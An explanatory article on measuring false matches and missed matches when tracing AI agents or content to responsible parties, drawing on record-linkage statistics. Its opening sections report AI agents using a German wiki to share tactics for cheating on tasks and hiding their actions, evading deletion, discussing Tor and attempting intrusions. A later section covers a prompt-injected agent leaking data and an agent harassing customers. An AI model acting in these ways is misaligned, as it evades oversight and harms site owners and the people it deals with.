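# Error rates in identity matching for AI agent registration and content provenance

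## What does it mean to match an AI agent or its output to a responsible party?

Identity matching is the task of deciding whether two pieces of information concern the same person or organisation. A hospital does it when it joins a patient's records from two clinics, and a statistical office does it when it links one census to the next. The task also arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing websites or sending messages, and for AI-generated text, images and sound. If an agent damages a website, or a generated recording deceives people, those affected may want to find the responsible party, meaning the person or organisation accountable for it. Proposed methods include registers of agents, searches through AI companies' logs, and watermarks or signed metadata in content. Each method can match an agent or piece of content to the wrong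 party, or fail to match it to the right one.

The question came up at DseWiki, an old and mostly dormant German-language wiki for programmers, which AI agents took over as a message board in the spring of 2026. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter for Reuters that September, describes more than 15,000 edits in which the agents exchanged tactics for cheating on tasks and for hiding what they did. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup pages.

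A moderator in that position has no obvious party to complain to. Outside researchers who found the activity in late August had only a few clues about who was responsible. About half of the users had chosen names that suggested a tie to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs showed that the traffic came largely from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses; ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* puts the share at about 98.5% of the agents' edits. OpenAI employees had also visited the site repeatedly after the episode. The clues correctly pointed to OpenAI, which confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, as Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune. Still, a username proves little when anyone can choose one, and Azure has many customers. Volunteers who looked for more such sites found likely agent activity on at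 least 14 websites but could not tie most of the new ones to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this problem agent attribution, which means identifying the operator responsible for deploying an agent from an observed interaction. They say it is difficult because the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor, the company that hosts the AI model. The victim sees what the agent did, along with source addresses and local logs. The vendor sees the model's inputs and outputs and the customer account behind them, but not what the agent then did elsewhere. Neither can link the agent's actions to the customer account alone. In the 2026 intrusion into the AI repository Hugging Face, attribution was possible only after the victim's investigation and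 OpenAI's were connected.

### Four links from an action to a party

Matching a wiki edit to the person or company responsible takes four links: action (or content) to AI system, system to session, session to account, and account to person or company. A session is one continuous run of exchanges with a model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls it an instance and ties it to a user and a history of interaction, so one person's chat with ChatGPT is an instance.

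Attempts to identify a bot can go wrong at the first step. In *A Scanner Named ARWP*, hrbrmstr (2026) traced an unknown bot, which called itself "arwp-scanner/0.1", through the logs of a personal website. An automated report on the site's traffic included a wrong guess that the bot was probing for WordPress. A search then found an open-source project whose code contains the bot's exact name, and all eight of the bot's network addresses fell within the ranges that GitHub publishes for its hosted job runners. hrbrmstr had therefore identified the tool and the host, but not the person who had started the job.

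Identifying the AI system behind an output does not identify the session that produced it. A large vendor runs many sessions at once, and the usernames on DseWiki were a poor guide to which session made an edit. TechSpot reports that the researchers' dataset lists 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names, but one session could sign with several names, and several sessions could share one.

The third link, from session to account, depends mostly on record-keeping. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor keeps a log for a limited time and that the log ties every model call to an account. The link fails if the log has expired, and it does not exist if the operator runs the model on its own machines. The log may also fail to identify the end user. Chan and colleagues mention chains of deployers, in which company A runs a system for company B, which modifies it and serves it to user C. In that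 case, A's log identifies only B.

The remaining step is to link the account to whoever is really using it. False details at enrolment, when a party is first checked and entered in a register, will break this link, and so will a stolen credential. Fortune (2026) reported that agents from the same swarm had left queries for FBI crime data in a publicly visible log, together with one user's access key. A stranger who copied such a key could send queries under its owner's name. Chocron and colleagues define the target as the operator, but their method identifies an account. Linking that account to the operator requires the vendor's customer information and, where needed, legal process.

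If each of the four links is right 99% of the time, and the links fail independently, the chance that all four hold is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96.

If each of the four links is correct 99% of the time, about four chains in a hundred contain at least one bad link. Whether the links fail independently makes little difference. Every link is correct in 96% of chains if the failures never coincide, and in 99% if they all fall on the same cases. A single weak link matters far more. If one link is correct 70% of the time and the other three 99%, every link is correct in only about 68% of chains.

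The product is the chance that every link is right. The chance of reaching the right party is slightly different, because two mistakes can cancel or a mistake can be harmless. For example, anyone who confused two of the 3,103 names on DseWiki would still have arrived at OpenAI. That confusion would matter to someone trying to stop one misbehaving agent, who needs the right session, but not to someone sending a letter of complaint, who needs only the right company.

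### The errors and their names

A *false match* is a decision that two things belong to the same party when they do not. A *false non-match* is a failure to link two things that do belong to the same party. In both cases the decision differs from the truth, and it helps to use separate words for the decision and the truth. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019), for instance, reserves "match" for the true status of a pair of records and "link" for the procedure's decision about it.

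Suppose investigators hold one trace from each of 200 agents, and a vendor holds a list of 5,000 accounts, each belonging to a different party. Each agent belongs to exactly one account on the list. Comparing every trace with every account gives 1,000,000 pairs, of which 200 are true matches. Suppose the matching procedure decides as follows:

| | Declared a match | Not declared a match | Total |
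|---|---|---|---|
| Same party | 180 | 20 (false non-matches) | 200 |
| Different parties | 60 (false matches) | 999,740 | 999,800 |
| Total | 240 | 999,760 | 1,000,000 |

The *false non-match rate* is the share of true matches that the procedure misses, here 20 out of 200, or 10%.

The investigators in the example are doing *identification*, which means searching many records for the one that fits. *Verification* is the narrower task of checking one claimed identity against one record, as when an agent presents an ID that names a company and the website checks whether the ID is genuine. DseWiki's moderator could at most have tried to verify the claim implied by a username like "OpenAIResearcher", but had nothing to check it against.

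Matching errors can be accidental or deliberate. *Evasion* is a false non-match that the responsible party causes on purpose, so it excludes cases where an agent hides its origin without that party intending it. For example, the agents on DseWiki discussed using Tor, software that hides where traffic comes from, but one of the researchers thought it extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted any of this. If the concealment had worked, the result would have been an ordinary false non-match. *Forged attribution* is a false match that someone causes on purpose to make another party look responsible. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to do this with agent IDs. An attacker can make up an ID and pretend that a trusted issuer wrote it, or use a genuine ID for the attacker's own agents. A *wrongful attribution* is a false match that leads someone to act against the party named, for example by suspending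 its account. If a reviewer catches the false match before anyone acts on it, it is an error but not a wrongful attribution.

Intent affects what any measured error rate means, because a test in which nobody tries to cheat gives little information about evasion or forgery. Chocron and colleagues therefore test their method separately against operators who try to hide and those who make no attempt to.

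### Two meanings of "false match rate"

Researchers use "false match rate" for two different quantities, both set out in *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes* (Haque and Mengersen, 2020). Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, whose 1969 theory underlies much of record linkage, divide the number of false links by the number of pairs that are truly non-matches. In the table, that is 60 out of 999,800, or about 0.006%. The rate Thomas Belin and Donald Rubin proposed in 1995, as given in *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (Haque and Mengersen, 2020), is the share of all links that are false. In the table, that is 60 out of 240, or 25%.

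Both figures are based on the same 60 mistakes, but the second is more than 4,000 times the first. The first is 60 divided by a huge number of pairs that nobody would have thought to connect, and the second is 60 divided by the 240 pairs that the procedure declared to be matches. The second is the figure that matters to a party on the list of suspects, because it means that one name in four on that list is wrong.

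Both usages are still current. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) compares two ways of linking records from California's Great Registers by having people check declared matches by hand, and reports a "false match rate" in Belin and Rubin's sense. Chocron and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" that divides by the inputs that should not match, the kind of denominator Fellegi and Sunter use. A reader who confuses the two rates can misjudge how trustworthy a system is by a factor of thousands, in either direction.

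From here on, *false match rate* means the share of comparisons between different parties that a procedure wrongly declares a match (0.006% in the example). The share of declared matches that are wrong (25% in the example) is the *false discovery rate*, a term that *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) also uses. The false match rate is useful for comparing procedures because it does not depend on how many true matches the data contain. The false discovery rate depends on that number, so the false match rate alone is not enough to calculate it.

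### Unique and partial identifiers

How often a matching procedure errs depends a good deal on the attributes it can compare. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) defines an identifier as an attribute that every agent in a domain has and that no two agents share. A partial identifier is an attribute with at least one value that several agents have in common. The paper's example is the model hash, a short digest of a model's weights, which are the numerical values it acquires in training. The hash can show which release an agent runs, but it cannot distinguish between two agents started from the same release because their hashes are identical.

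Most of the clues in the DseWiki case were partial in this way. An Azure address, for example, narrows the field to Azure's customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that IP addresses may help attribute an incident but may not reliably identify an agent instance. Chocron and colleagues point out that methods that recognise a model by its characteristic answers have the same limit, because they identify only the model, which many accounts use at once.

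Whether an identifier is unique also depends on what it is meant to identify. An account number identifies one account, but the account's holder may have dozens of sessions running. Chan and colleagues note that API tokens, the keys programs use to access a service, usually identify a user or a device and do not allow tracking of the same entity from one service to another.

Partial identifiers can support a match when combined. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined three attempts by agents to break into public data providers. They tied two of them, against Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the DseWiki swarm because the targets, tactics and timing coincided. They did not directly link the third, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, and were even less confident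 that some activity from November 2025 came from the same agents. On the day they published, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had been involved in breaches of Australian government websites, which probably overlap with the Australian attempt. This gives the method some support in one case but doesn't show how often such reasoning is wrong.

An agent can present a unique identifier that belongs to another agent, so the identifier is not proof either. Ramil and colleagues therefore also require a digital signature that only the holder of the agent's private key can make. Many proposed agent registers rely on such signatures.

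### Naming an account and blaming its holder

Even if all four links hold and the vendor names the right account, the account holder may have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that comes across an instruction planted on a web page and begins to send out private data. The person who planted the instruction appears nowhere in the chain. In another of their examples, nobody hijacks the agent. A company tells its agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and ends up harassing customers. They class both cases as unintentional harm, and say that this label leaves open whether the operator is ultimately responsible.

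*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces a harmful action from developer to operator to user, then through the agent's reasoning steps and external tools, and finds that no single party or step is obviously responsible. It adds that attackers can design their attacks to spread responsibility as widely as possible. Assigning blame therefore requires evidence that no identifier contains, such as how the operator configured the agent, what the user asked for and what the agent read. Correctly matching the action to its session helps, because the session's record may show an instruction that an attacker planted.

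In a two-by-two table, the hijacked customer counts as a correct match, so a procedure with no false matches could still lead to the punishment of blameless people. The purpose of the match also matters, because the holder of a hijacked account is the right person to warn but quite possibly the wrong person to prosecute. Chocron and colleagues want vendors and those who send them requests to set the threshold for a match according to how much damage a false match would do, and to review each match before acting on it. A mistaken warning requires only an apology, while a mistaken suspension can shut down a business that had no part in the harm.

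## How does record linkage decide that two records belong to one party?

Chocron and colleagues want vendors to set a threshold for a match, which requires a score. Statisticians have calculated such scores since the 1950s for record linkage, which matches identities across files that share no reliable ID number. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) describes the first automatic system, in which Howard Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. Their 1959 program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

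Ten years later Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, gave this approach a mathematical basis. National statistical offices still treat their method as the standard for probabilistic linkage, according to *On linkage bias-correction for estimators using iterated bootstraps* (2025). The calculation would work equally well on records that don't describe people, such as a list of accounts and the traces an agent leaves, if someone can estimate how often each detail agrees by chance.

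### Scoring one pair of records

The method compares two records field by field, such as surname with surname and birth date with birth date. It uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same party. It is below 1 because people move, marry and make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different parties.

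If the field agrees, the pair's score rises by log2(m/u). If it disagrees, the score changes by log2((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. A missing value adds nothing. The pair's score is the sum over all fields, and because the logarithms are base 2, each extra point doubles the evidence for a match.

Suppose that surname has an m of 0.95 and a u of 0.001, and that birth date has an m of 0.97 and a u of 0.00004, or one in 25,000. Agreement on surname is then 0.95/0.001 = 950 times as likely for one person's records as for two people's, which is worth 9.9 points. Agreement on birth date has a ratio of 24,250 and is worth 14.6 points. Disagreement costs 4.3 points for surname and 5.1 for birth date. If both fields agree, the score is 24.5, and the combined ratio, known as the likelihood ratio, is

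950 × 24,250 ≈ 23 million.

Using a single u for all surnames is a simplification, since two strangers are much more likely to share a common name than a rare one. Fellegi and Sunter therefore let the weight depend on the name, so agreement on a rarer name counts for more. But typing errors are more frequent in rare names, and Haque and Mengersen note that this can make the frequency tables misleading.

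### From a score to a probability

A likelihood ratio of 23 million sounds conclusive, but it is not the probability of a match. Suppose the file holds 10 million people, exactly one of whom is the right one. Before any comparison, the odds that a given record is the right one are about 1 to 10 million. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives

23 million × (1 / 10 million) ≈ 2.3,

or odds of about 2.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 70%.

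Counting people gives the same answer. Each stranger has a chance of 0.001 × 0.00004, or 4 in 100 million, of agreeing on both fields, so a file of 10 million should contain about 0.4 such strangers. The right record has a chance of 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.92, of agreeing on both. On average, then, about 1.32 records agree on both fields, made up of 0.92 right records and 0.4 strangers.

A third field can decide whether two records are linked, or it can barely change the result. The table uses values for English hospital records from *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, which gives sex an m of 0.9 and a u of 0.5, and postcode an m of 0.68 and a u of 0.00001.

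| Third field | Probability of a match if it agrees | Probability if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 81% | 32% |
| Postcode | over 99.999% | 42% |

Agreement on postcode is strong evidence that two records belong to the same patient, because few strangers share a postcode. Disagreement on postcode is weaker evidence against a match than disagreement on sex, because the same patient's postcode often differs between two records.

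The hospital researchers chose their cut-off partly by eye. They looked at a histogram of scores, tried thresholds of 10, 20 and 30, reviewed the types of link each one added, and settled on 21.5. That cut-off would not suit every file, because in the search among 10 million people, a record scoring 21.5 would have only a 23% chance of being the right one.

A simpler approach skips the scores and requires exact agreement on a fixed set of fields. According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, such rules tend to miss matches, since one recording error can break a link, but typically produce few false ones. False matches are rare only if the fields distinguish people well. In *FlexRL*, Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026) tested exact agreement on birth year, sex, marital status, region of birth and occupation, using two waves of an Italian household survey in the region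 of Emilia-Romagna. The rule found 710 of the 898 true matches, along with 3,494 false ones.

### Two thresholds and a review band

Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions about a pair of records: match, no match, and "possible link", which a person reviews. Two score thresholds separate these decisions, and the scores between the thresholds form the review band. Two fields that each either agree or disagree give only four possible outcomes, so the whole rule for the search among 10 million people fits in a table.

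| Surname | Birth date | Score | Chance that the right record has this outcome | Other people expected to have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 24.5 | 92.15% | 0.4 |
| Differs | Agrees | 10.2 | 4.85% | 400 |
| Agrees | Differs | 4.8 | 2.85% | 10,000 |
| Differs | Differs | −9.4 | 0.15% | 9.99 million |

With thresholds of 20 and 5, the false match rate is 4 in 100 million, and the procedure rejects the right record 3% of the time. The second row goes to review, so a clerk has to look through about 400 records for a 4.85% chance that the right one is among them. Without the review band, the procedure misses the right record almost 8% of the time if everything below 20 is treated as a non-match, or matches about 400 wrong people per search if everything above 10 is treated as a match.

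Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule based on the same comparisons, with the same false match and false non-match rates, sends fewer pairs to review than this method. The user first sets the highest acceptable value for each rate, depending on how harmful each error would be. The method then ranks all possible outcomes by m/u. It declares matches from the top down until it reaches the false match limit, and non-matches from the bottom up until it reaches the false non-match limit. The remaining outcomes go to review. The ranking keeps the review group small because declaring an outcome a match adds true matches in proportion to m and false matches in proportion to u, so the outcomes with the highest m/u add the most true matches for each false match.

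Fellegi and Sunter point out that their theorem does not account for the share of true matches among all pairs, so it does not guarantee that most declared matches are right. An optimal rule can still produce a list in which 30% of the matches are wrong.

In *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage*, Fellegi adds a rule of thumb that the false match rate should normally be far below the false non-match rate, because non-matching pairs far outnumber matching ones. In the earlier example of 200 agents and 5,000 accounts, missing 10% of the true matches means 20 misses. Limiting false matches to 20 would require a false match rate of 0.002%.

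The result also depends on knowing m and u, and on judging each pair separately. Binette and Steorts give the example of a rule that looks at one pair at a time and can link a birth to two different marriages, even though a birth cannot result from both. Later methods add a one-to-one constraint, under which each record in one file can match at most one record in the other.

### When fields are not independent

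Adding up the weights is valid only if the fields are independent among matching pairs and also among non-matching pairs. Fellegi's example of a violation is given name and sex. Two strangers both called Mary will almost certainly agree on sex too, so the agreement on sex is hardly new evidence, but the method still adds weight for it. Fellegi suggests merging the two into a single field.

The damage can be much greater than a point or so. In the search among 10 million people, suppose that surname, birth date and postcode all agree. If the fields are independent, the odds in favour of a match are about 157,000 to 1. But twins who live together usually share all three. If one person in a hundred has a twin whose record shows the same three values, the true odds are only about 63 to 1. The chance of a false match is then about 1 in 64, roughly 2,500 times the chance calculated by assuming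 independence.

Clues about AI agents may overlap in the same way. If two unrelated customers run the same model on the same cloud service, their agents could have similar network addresses, writing style and tactics. Counting these as three independent agreements would overstate the evidence that the agents have one operator.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage was "quite robust" to such dependence if the files contained enough identifying information. A 2019 comparison by Xu and colleagues, described by Binette and Steorts, partly supports them. Modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields were weak but made little difference when they were strong. However, even when strong fields rank the right pairs highest, the match probabilities may be wrong. Fellegi and Sunter warned that the weights lose their probabilistic meaning under dependence. A good ranking is therefore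 not enough for anyone who wants to suspend an account because a match is "99% certain".

### Blocking and the matches it loses

Two files of 100,000 records each form 10 billion pairs, too many to compare in 1969 and still a burden for some methods. *Blocking* reduces the work by comparing only records that share a key, such as a birth year or the first letters of a surname, and treating all other pairs as non-matches. This slightly lowers the false match rate, because it excludes some pairs that the method would have linked wrongly, but it raises the false non-match rate, because it also excludes true matches whose records have different keys.

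In the search among 10 million people, blocking on surname leaves only about 10,000 records to compare, but it misses the right record in the 5% of cases where the surname differs. A second pass that adds every record with the same birth date raises the total to about 10,400 records and misses the right one only when both surname and birth date differ, which happens in 0.15% of cases.

According to Fellegi, the ideal key almost never differs between two records of the same person and divides the file into many small groups. Few fields do both, so a common compromise is a code for how a name sounds. In an example from Newcombe's files, a husband appears as "Ayad" in the marriage record and "Ayot" in the birth record, but both names have the code A300, so the records end up in the same block.

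Blocking can have side effects even when the key contains no errors. Robach and colleagues linked the full Italian survey, with about 20,000 people in each wave, using region as the key. Region agreed for all the true matches, so blocking on it should not have lost any of them. Blocking changed little for fastLink, a widely used program based on the Fellegi-Sunter model. For their own method, FlexRL, it cut the false discovery rate from 57% to 31%, but it also cut the share of true matches found from 39% to 28%. Without blocking, four of the seven software packages they compared ran out of memory.

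Linkage misses some groups of people more than others. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* linked the voter registers of Alameda County, California, for 1932 and 1936. The researchers cut the number of possible pairs from about 75 billion to about 850 million by requiring agreement on the first three letters of either the given name or the surname. Most women who married between the two elections changed both surname and address. The registers contain too little other information to link them, whichever pairs one compares, so the researchers had to leave these women out of the analysis.

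### Checking links by hand

In real applications nobody has a list of the true matches, so the error rates have to be estimated. The most direct way is *clerical review*, in which people inspect a sample of pairs and judge whether each is a match. The California researchers used it to compare fastLink with a Bayesian model on the same registers. The Bayesian model applies the one-to-one constraint while it estimates the match probabilities, whereas fastLink applies it only afterwards.

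The researchers registered their plan in advance and drew 800 links, half of them for voters whose address had changed. The person who judged the links saw the records but not which method had produced them. These are the shares of links that were wrong:

| | Bayesian model | fastLink |
|---|---|---|
| All links | 11% | 27% |
| Voters who had moved | 6% | 46% |
| Voters who had not moved | 12% | 11% |

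Almost all of the difference comes from people who had moved, whose addresses could not confirm the link. The Bayesian model had a lower error rate even though it made more links, about 132,000 against fastLink's 79,000. Of the links that both methods made, 3.5% were wrong, compared with 75% of those that only fastLink made. Disagreement between two methods is therefore a useful warning that a link may be wrong.

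The researchers accepted a fastLink link only if the program gave it a probability of at least 90%. If those probabilities had been accurate, fewer than 10% of the links would have been wrong, but 27% were. The comparison comes from the developers of the Bayesian model and covers a single county. The two methods used different cut-offs, but when the researchers varied the cut-offs, the Bayesian model still made more links at any given error rate.

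Clerical review also has limits. The reviewer in California could not decide on 49 of the 800 pairs. Counting all of these as wrong raises the two overall figures to 14% and 29%. Reviewers also make mistakes. Lecture slides in Eustat's *Record Linkage* put false matches at 5% when 3,000 clerks did all the matching, and at 0.2% when a computer made three quarters of the matches and 200 clerks handled the rest. Review is also expensive, as Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024) point out in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*.

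Missed matches are even harder to find by hand. In the example of the 5,000 accounts, the 20 missed matches are among the 999,760 pairs that the procedure did not link. A random sample of 1,000 of those pairs would have about a 2% chance of containing a missed match.

### Estimating errors without checking

*Mixture models* estimate the errors from the scores alone. They treat the scores as a blend of two groups, a small one of true matches with mostly high scores and a huge one of non-matches with mostly low scores. Expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm, starts from guesses for m and u and calculates each pair's probability of being a match. It then re-estimates m and u from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Adding up each link's probability of being wrong gives the expected number of false matches. Ten links that each have a 90% probability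 of being a match should include one false match on average.

This takes almost no effort, but the estimate is only as good as the model behind it. Haque and Mengersen report that one well-known version, by Belin and Rubin, works well when the two groups of scores are clearly separate and depends on good training data. Dependence between fields distorts the estimate too. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* found that 70% of fastLink's links between the 2016 and 2020 waves of the Italian survey were false, although the program's own probabilities implied only about 13%.

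Dasylva and colleagues at Statistics Canada avoid the independence assumption by counting how many links each record receives. Suppose one file is a complete census without duplicates, so that every record in the other file has exactly one true partner. A record with no links is then a missed match, and a record with three links has at least two false ones. They fit a statistical model to these counts to estimate the rates of missed and false links. The approach does not work for procedures that allow each record only one link, because it relies on surplus links to detect errors.

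*False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) proposes a method that works with any linkage procedure. It plants decoys, which are invented records that resemble the real ones in one of the files. A decoy belongs to nobody, so any link to a decoy is false. Suppose someone adds 500 decoys to the list of 5,000 accounts and the procedure links six of them. The real accounts are ten times as numerous, so they should have attracted about 60 false links. If the procedure made 240 links to real accounts, the estimated false discovery rate is

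6 × (5,000 / 500) / 240 = 25%.

The researchers recommend adding decoys equal to about 10% of the larger file. With fewer, the estimates vary too much from one run to the next, and with many more, the linkage procedure becomes more conservative. Across their tests, the estimates were off by about 15% of the true value on average, but some were poor. For fastLink on a survey of older Americans, the estimated share of false links was about 63%, while the true share was 49%.

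Robach and colleagues have since tested decoys on the Emilia-Romagna survey, which has dependent fields because occupation is associated with sex. At the threshold they chose, 16% of the links were false. The decoys gave an estimate of 10%, which was much closer than the 2% estimated from the model's own scores. In a simulation with a version of FlexRL that allows for details changing over time, the decoys overestimated the error, giving 37% when the true figure was 18%.

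Decoys don't measure missed matches. Because they resemble ordinary records, they measure only accidental agreement. A low estimate from decoys is therefore no evidence that people rarely set up accounts to look like another party's.

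## Why do small error rates produce many wrongful matches?

Matching systems make so many comparisons that false matches can be common even when any two different parties are extremely unlikely to match by accident. If a procedure wrongly matches different parties once in a million comparisons, searching a list of ten million people for one person should produce about ten false matches. How many of these lead to wrongful attributions depends on whether anyone checks the matches before acting on them.

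### Searching a large register

Let f be the false match rate and N the number of records in the register. Each record that belongs to someone else has a chance f of matching falsely, so a search should produce about

N × f

false matches. A single record avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N records avoid one with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

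1 − (1 − f)^N.

With a false match rate of one in a million, the two formulas give:

| Records searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

In the earlier search by surname and birth date, with 0.4 strangers expected, the chance of at least one was 33%.

The first formula holds even if the comparisons are not independent, but the second requires independence. False matches tend to cluster, because some people have common names and others have rare ones. An average of ten false matches per search could mean ten for everybody, or a hundred for one person in ten and none for the rest.

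Keeping only the record with the highest score removes most false matches when the right party is in the register, but it doesn't help when the right party is absent, because the top record is wrong whatever its score. This happens when a vendor searches its logs for an agent that ran on a competitor's model.

The other remedy is a lower false match rate. To keep the chance of any false match at 1% per search in a register of 10 million, f has to be about one in a billion. Even then, an office that runs 1,000 searches a day should expect ten false matches a day.

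### Removing duplicates from a register

The numbers grow faster when the aim is to make sure that nobody has enrolled twice. That requires comparing every entry with every other entry, which makes

N(N − 1)/2

pairs. For 10 million entries this is about 5 × 10^13, or 50 trillion. At a false match rate of one in a million, the result is 50 million false pairs, and the average entry appears in ten of them. Doubling the register doubles the false matches in a single search, but it quadruples the false pairs here. A register needs only about 1,415 entries to produce one expected false pair.

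Checking each applicant at enrolment spreads the comparisons over time without reducing their number. The first applicant is compared with no entries and the last with almost 10 million, so the average applicant has about five false matches, and the total is again 50 million.

If 100,000 parties really have enrolled twice, a procedure that finds all of them would still return 500 times as many false pairs. With a false match rate of one in 10 billion, it would return about 5,000 false pairs, just under 5% of the declared duplicates. Officials who compare voter rolls to find people registered in two places make comparisons on this scale, usually with little more than names and birth dates.

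### When offenders are rare

A test that examines accounts one at a time, without comparing them, can run into the same difficulty. Suppose that one account in 10,000 breaks a platform's rules, and that a test catches 95% of the offenders but also flags 1% of the innocent accounts. Among a million accounts there are 100 offenders, of whom the test flags 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent accounts. The share of flags that are right, known as the precision, is

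95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

More than 99% of the flags are wrong, although the test errs on only 1% of innocent accounts. Anyone who concludes from the 1% that a flagged account is 99% likely to be an offender has ignored the base rate, the share of offenders among the accounts examined. If p is the base rate, s the share of offenders that the test catches and q the share of innocent accounts that it flags, the precision is

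p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × q).

The same test gives very different results at other base rates:

| Offenders among the accounts tested | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |

Catching more offenders would barely raise the test's precision, which would reach only 0.99% even if the test caught all 100. Flagging fewer innocent accounts would raise it far more, but the test could flag only about one innocent account in 10,500 for half of its flags to be right.

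It is often easier to raise the base rate by testing only accounts that are already suspected for some reason. One way is to run a second test on the accounts flagged by the first. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent, it leaves about 90 offenders and 100 innocent accounts, so 47% of the remaining flags are correct. But if the same harmless habit triggers both tests, the second will flag many of the same innocent accounts.

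Searching a register is also a base-rate problem. If one of N records is the correct match, the base rate is 1/N, which falls with every new entry.

### What happened with 25 million people

Statistics Canada researchers had a rare chance to count these errors exactly, because the two files they linked shared a unique identifier. In *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019) linked two administrative files from the same source, one for 2012 with 25.4 million people and one for 2015 with 26.9 million. They used the identifier only to find out which pairs were true matches. They studied the 23.9 million people who appeared in both files, which makes about 571 trillion possible pairs.

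Their blocking rule selected pairs with the same year and month of birth and similar-sounding family names and cities. For each name and city, it compared the first three characters of a sound code. These are the results:

| | Selected by the rule | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 20.1 million | 3.8 million |
| Different people | 78.9 million | about 571 trillion |

The paper reports that the rule wrongly selected only 0.0000144% of the non-matching pairs, or about one in 7 million. Even so, false pairs outnumbered true ones by almost four to one among the pairs it selected. The average record had 3.3 false candidates. The rule also missed 15.8% of the true matches.

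The 78.9 million false pairs were only candidates for links. Scoring can reject false pairs by using details that the blocking rule left out, such as the day of birth. If strangers' birthdays fall evenly across the month, requiring the same day would leave about 2.6 million of the false pairs. But scoring cannot recover the 3.8 million true matches that the rule missed.

Much of the result is due to population size. In a population a tenth as large, with the same mix of names, birth dates and cities, the same rule would give each record about 0.33 false candidates. About 28% of candidates would then be false, instead of 80%, at the same false match rate.

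Dasylva and colleagues point out that linkage remains workable as a population grows only if the fields carry more information. On the base-2 scores described earlier, a pair needs one extra point for each doubling of the population, or about 3.3 for a tenfold increase, to keep the same probability of being a match. Surnames and birth dates don't become more distinctive as a country grows, so the extra points have to come from additional fields.

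### Face search and the cost of a stricter threshold

Without more information, the only way to limit false matches in a larger register is to require a higher score, which causes more misses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures this trade-off in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. In the one-to-many part, algorithms search a gallery of enrolled people for a face.

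NIST counts errors per search. Its *false positive identification rate* is how often a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns a match. This corresponds to 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate for a single comparison and N is the number of people in the gallery, so it is much higher than f. Its *false negative identification rate* is how often a search for an enrolled person fails to return that person.

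*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports results for a gallery of 12 million people with one police photograph each. The most accurate algorithms ranked the right person first in all but about 0.1% of searches. That figure applies when every search returns a list of candidates for a human to review. Automatic use needs a score threshold, because otherwise a search for someone not in the gallery would always return a match. When the threshold allowed only one such search in 1,000 to return a false match, the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% of enrolled people, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 8%.

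The threshold has to be very strict because each search involves so many comparisons. Grother and colleagues describe 331,201 searches of a 12-million-record gallery for people who are not in it, which amounts to almost 4 trillion comparisons. A false positive identification rate of 0.25% means about 828 false positives, or one in roughly 5 billion comparisons. Multiplying that last rate by the 12 million records gives 0.25%, as the N × f formula predicts. The conversion strictly applies only to algorithms that compare the face with each record separately. For those, a gallery ten times as large would need a false match rate ten times lower for the same share of searches to return a false positive.

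Misses rise steeply at strict thresholds because the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap. Some enrolled people score low because their photographs are old or poor, and some strangers score very high because they are twins or lookalikes of enrolled people. A few apparent false matches are actually one person enrolled under two identities, so mistakes in the register also affect the measured error rate. In the 2021 tests, the ageing of faces over periods of up to 18 years increased misses considerably more than growth of the gallery to 12 million people did.

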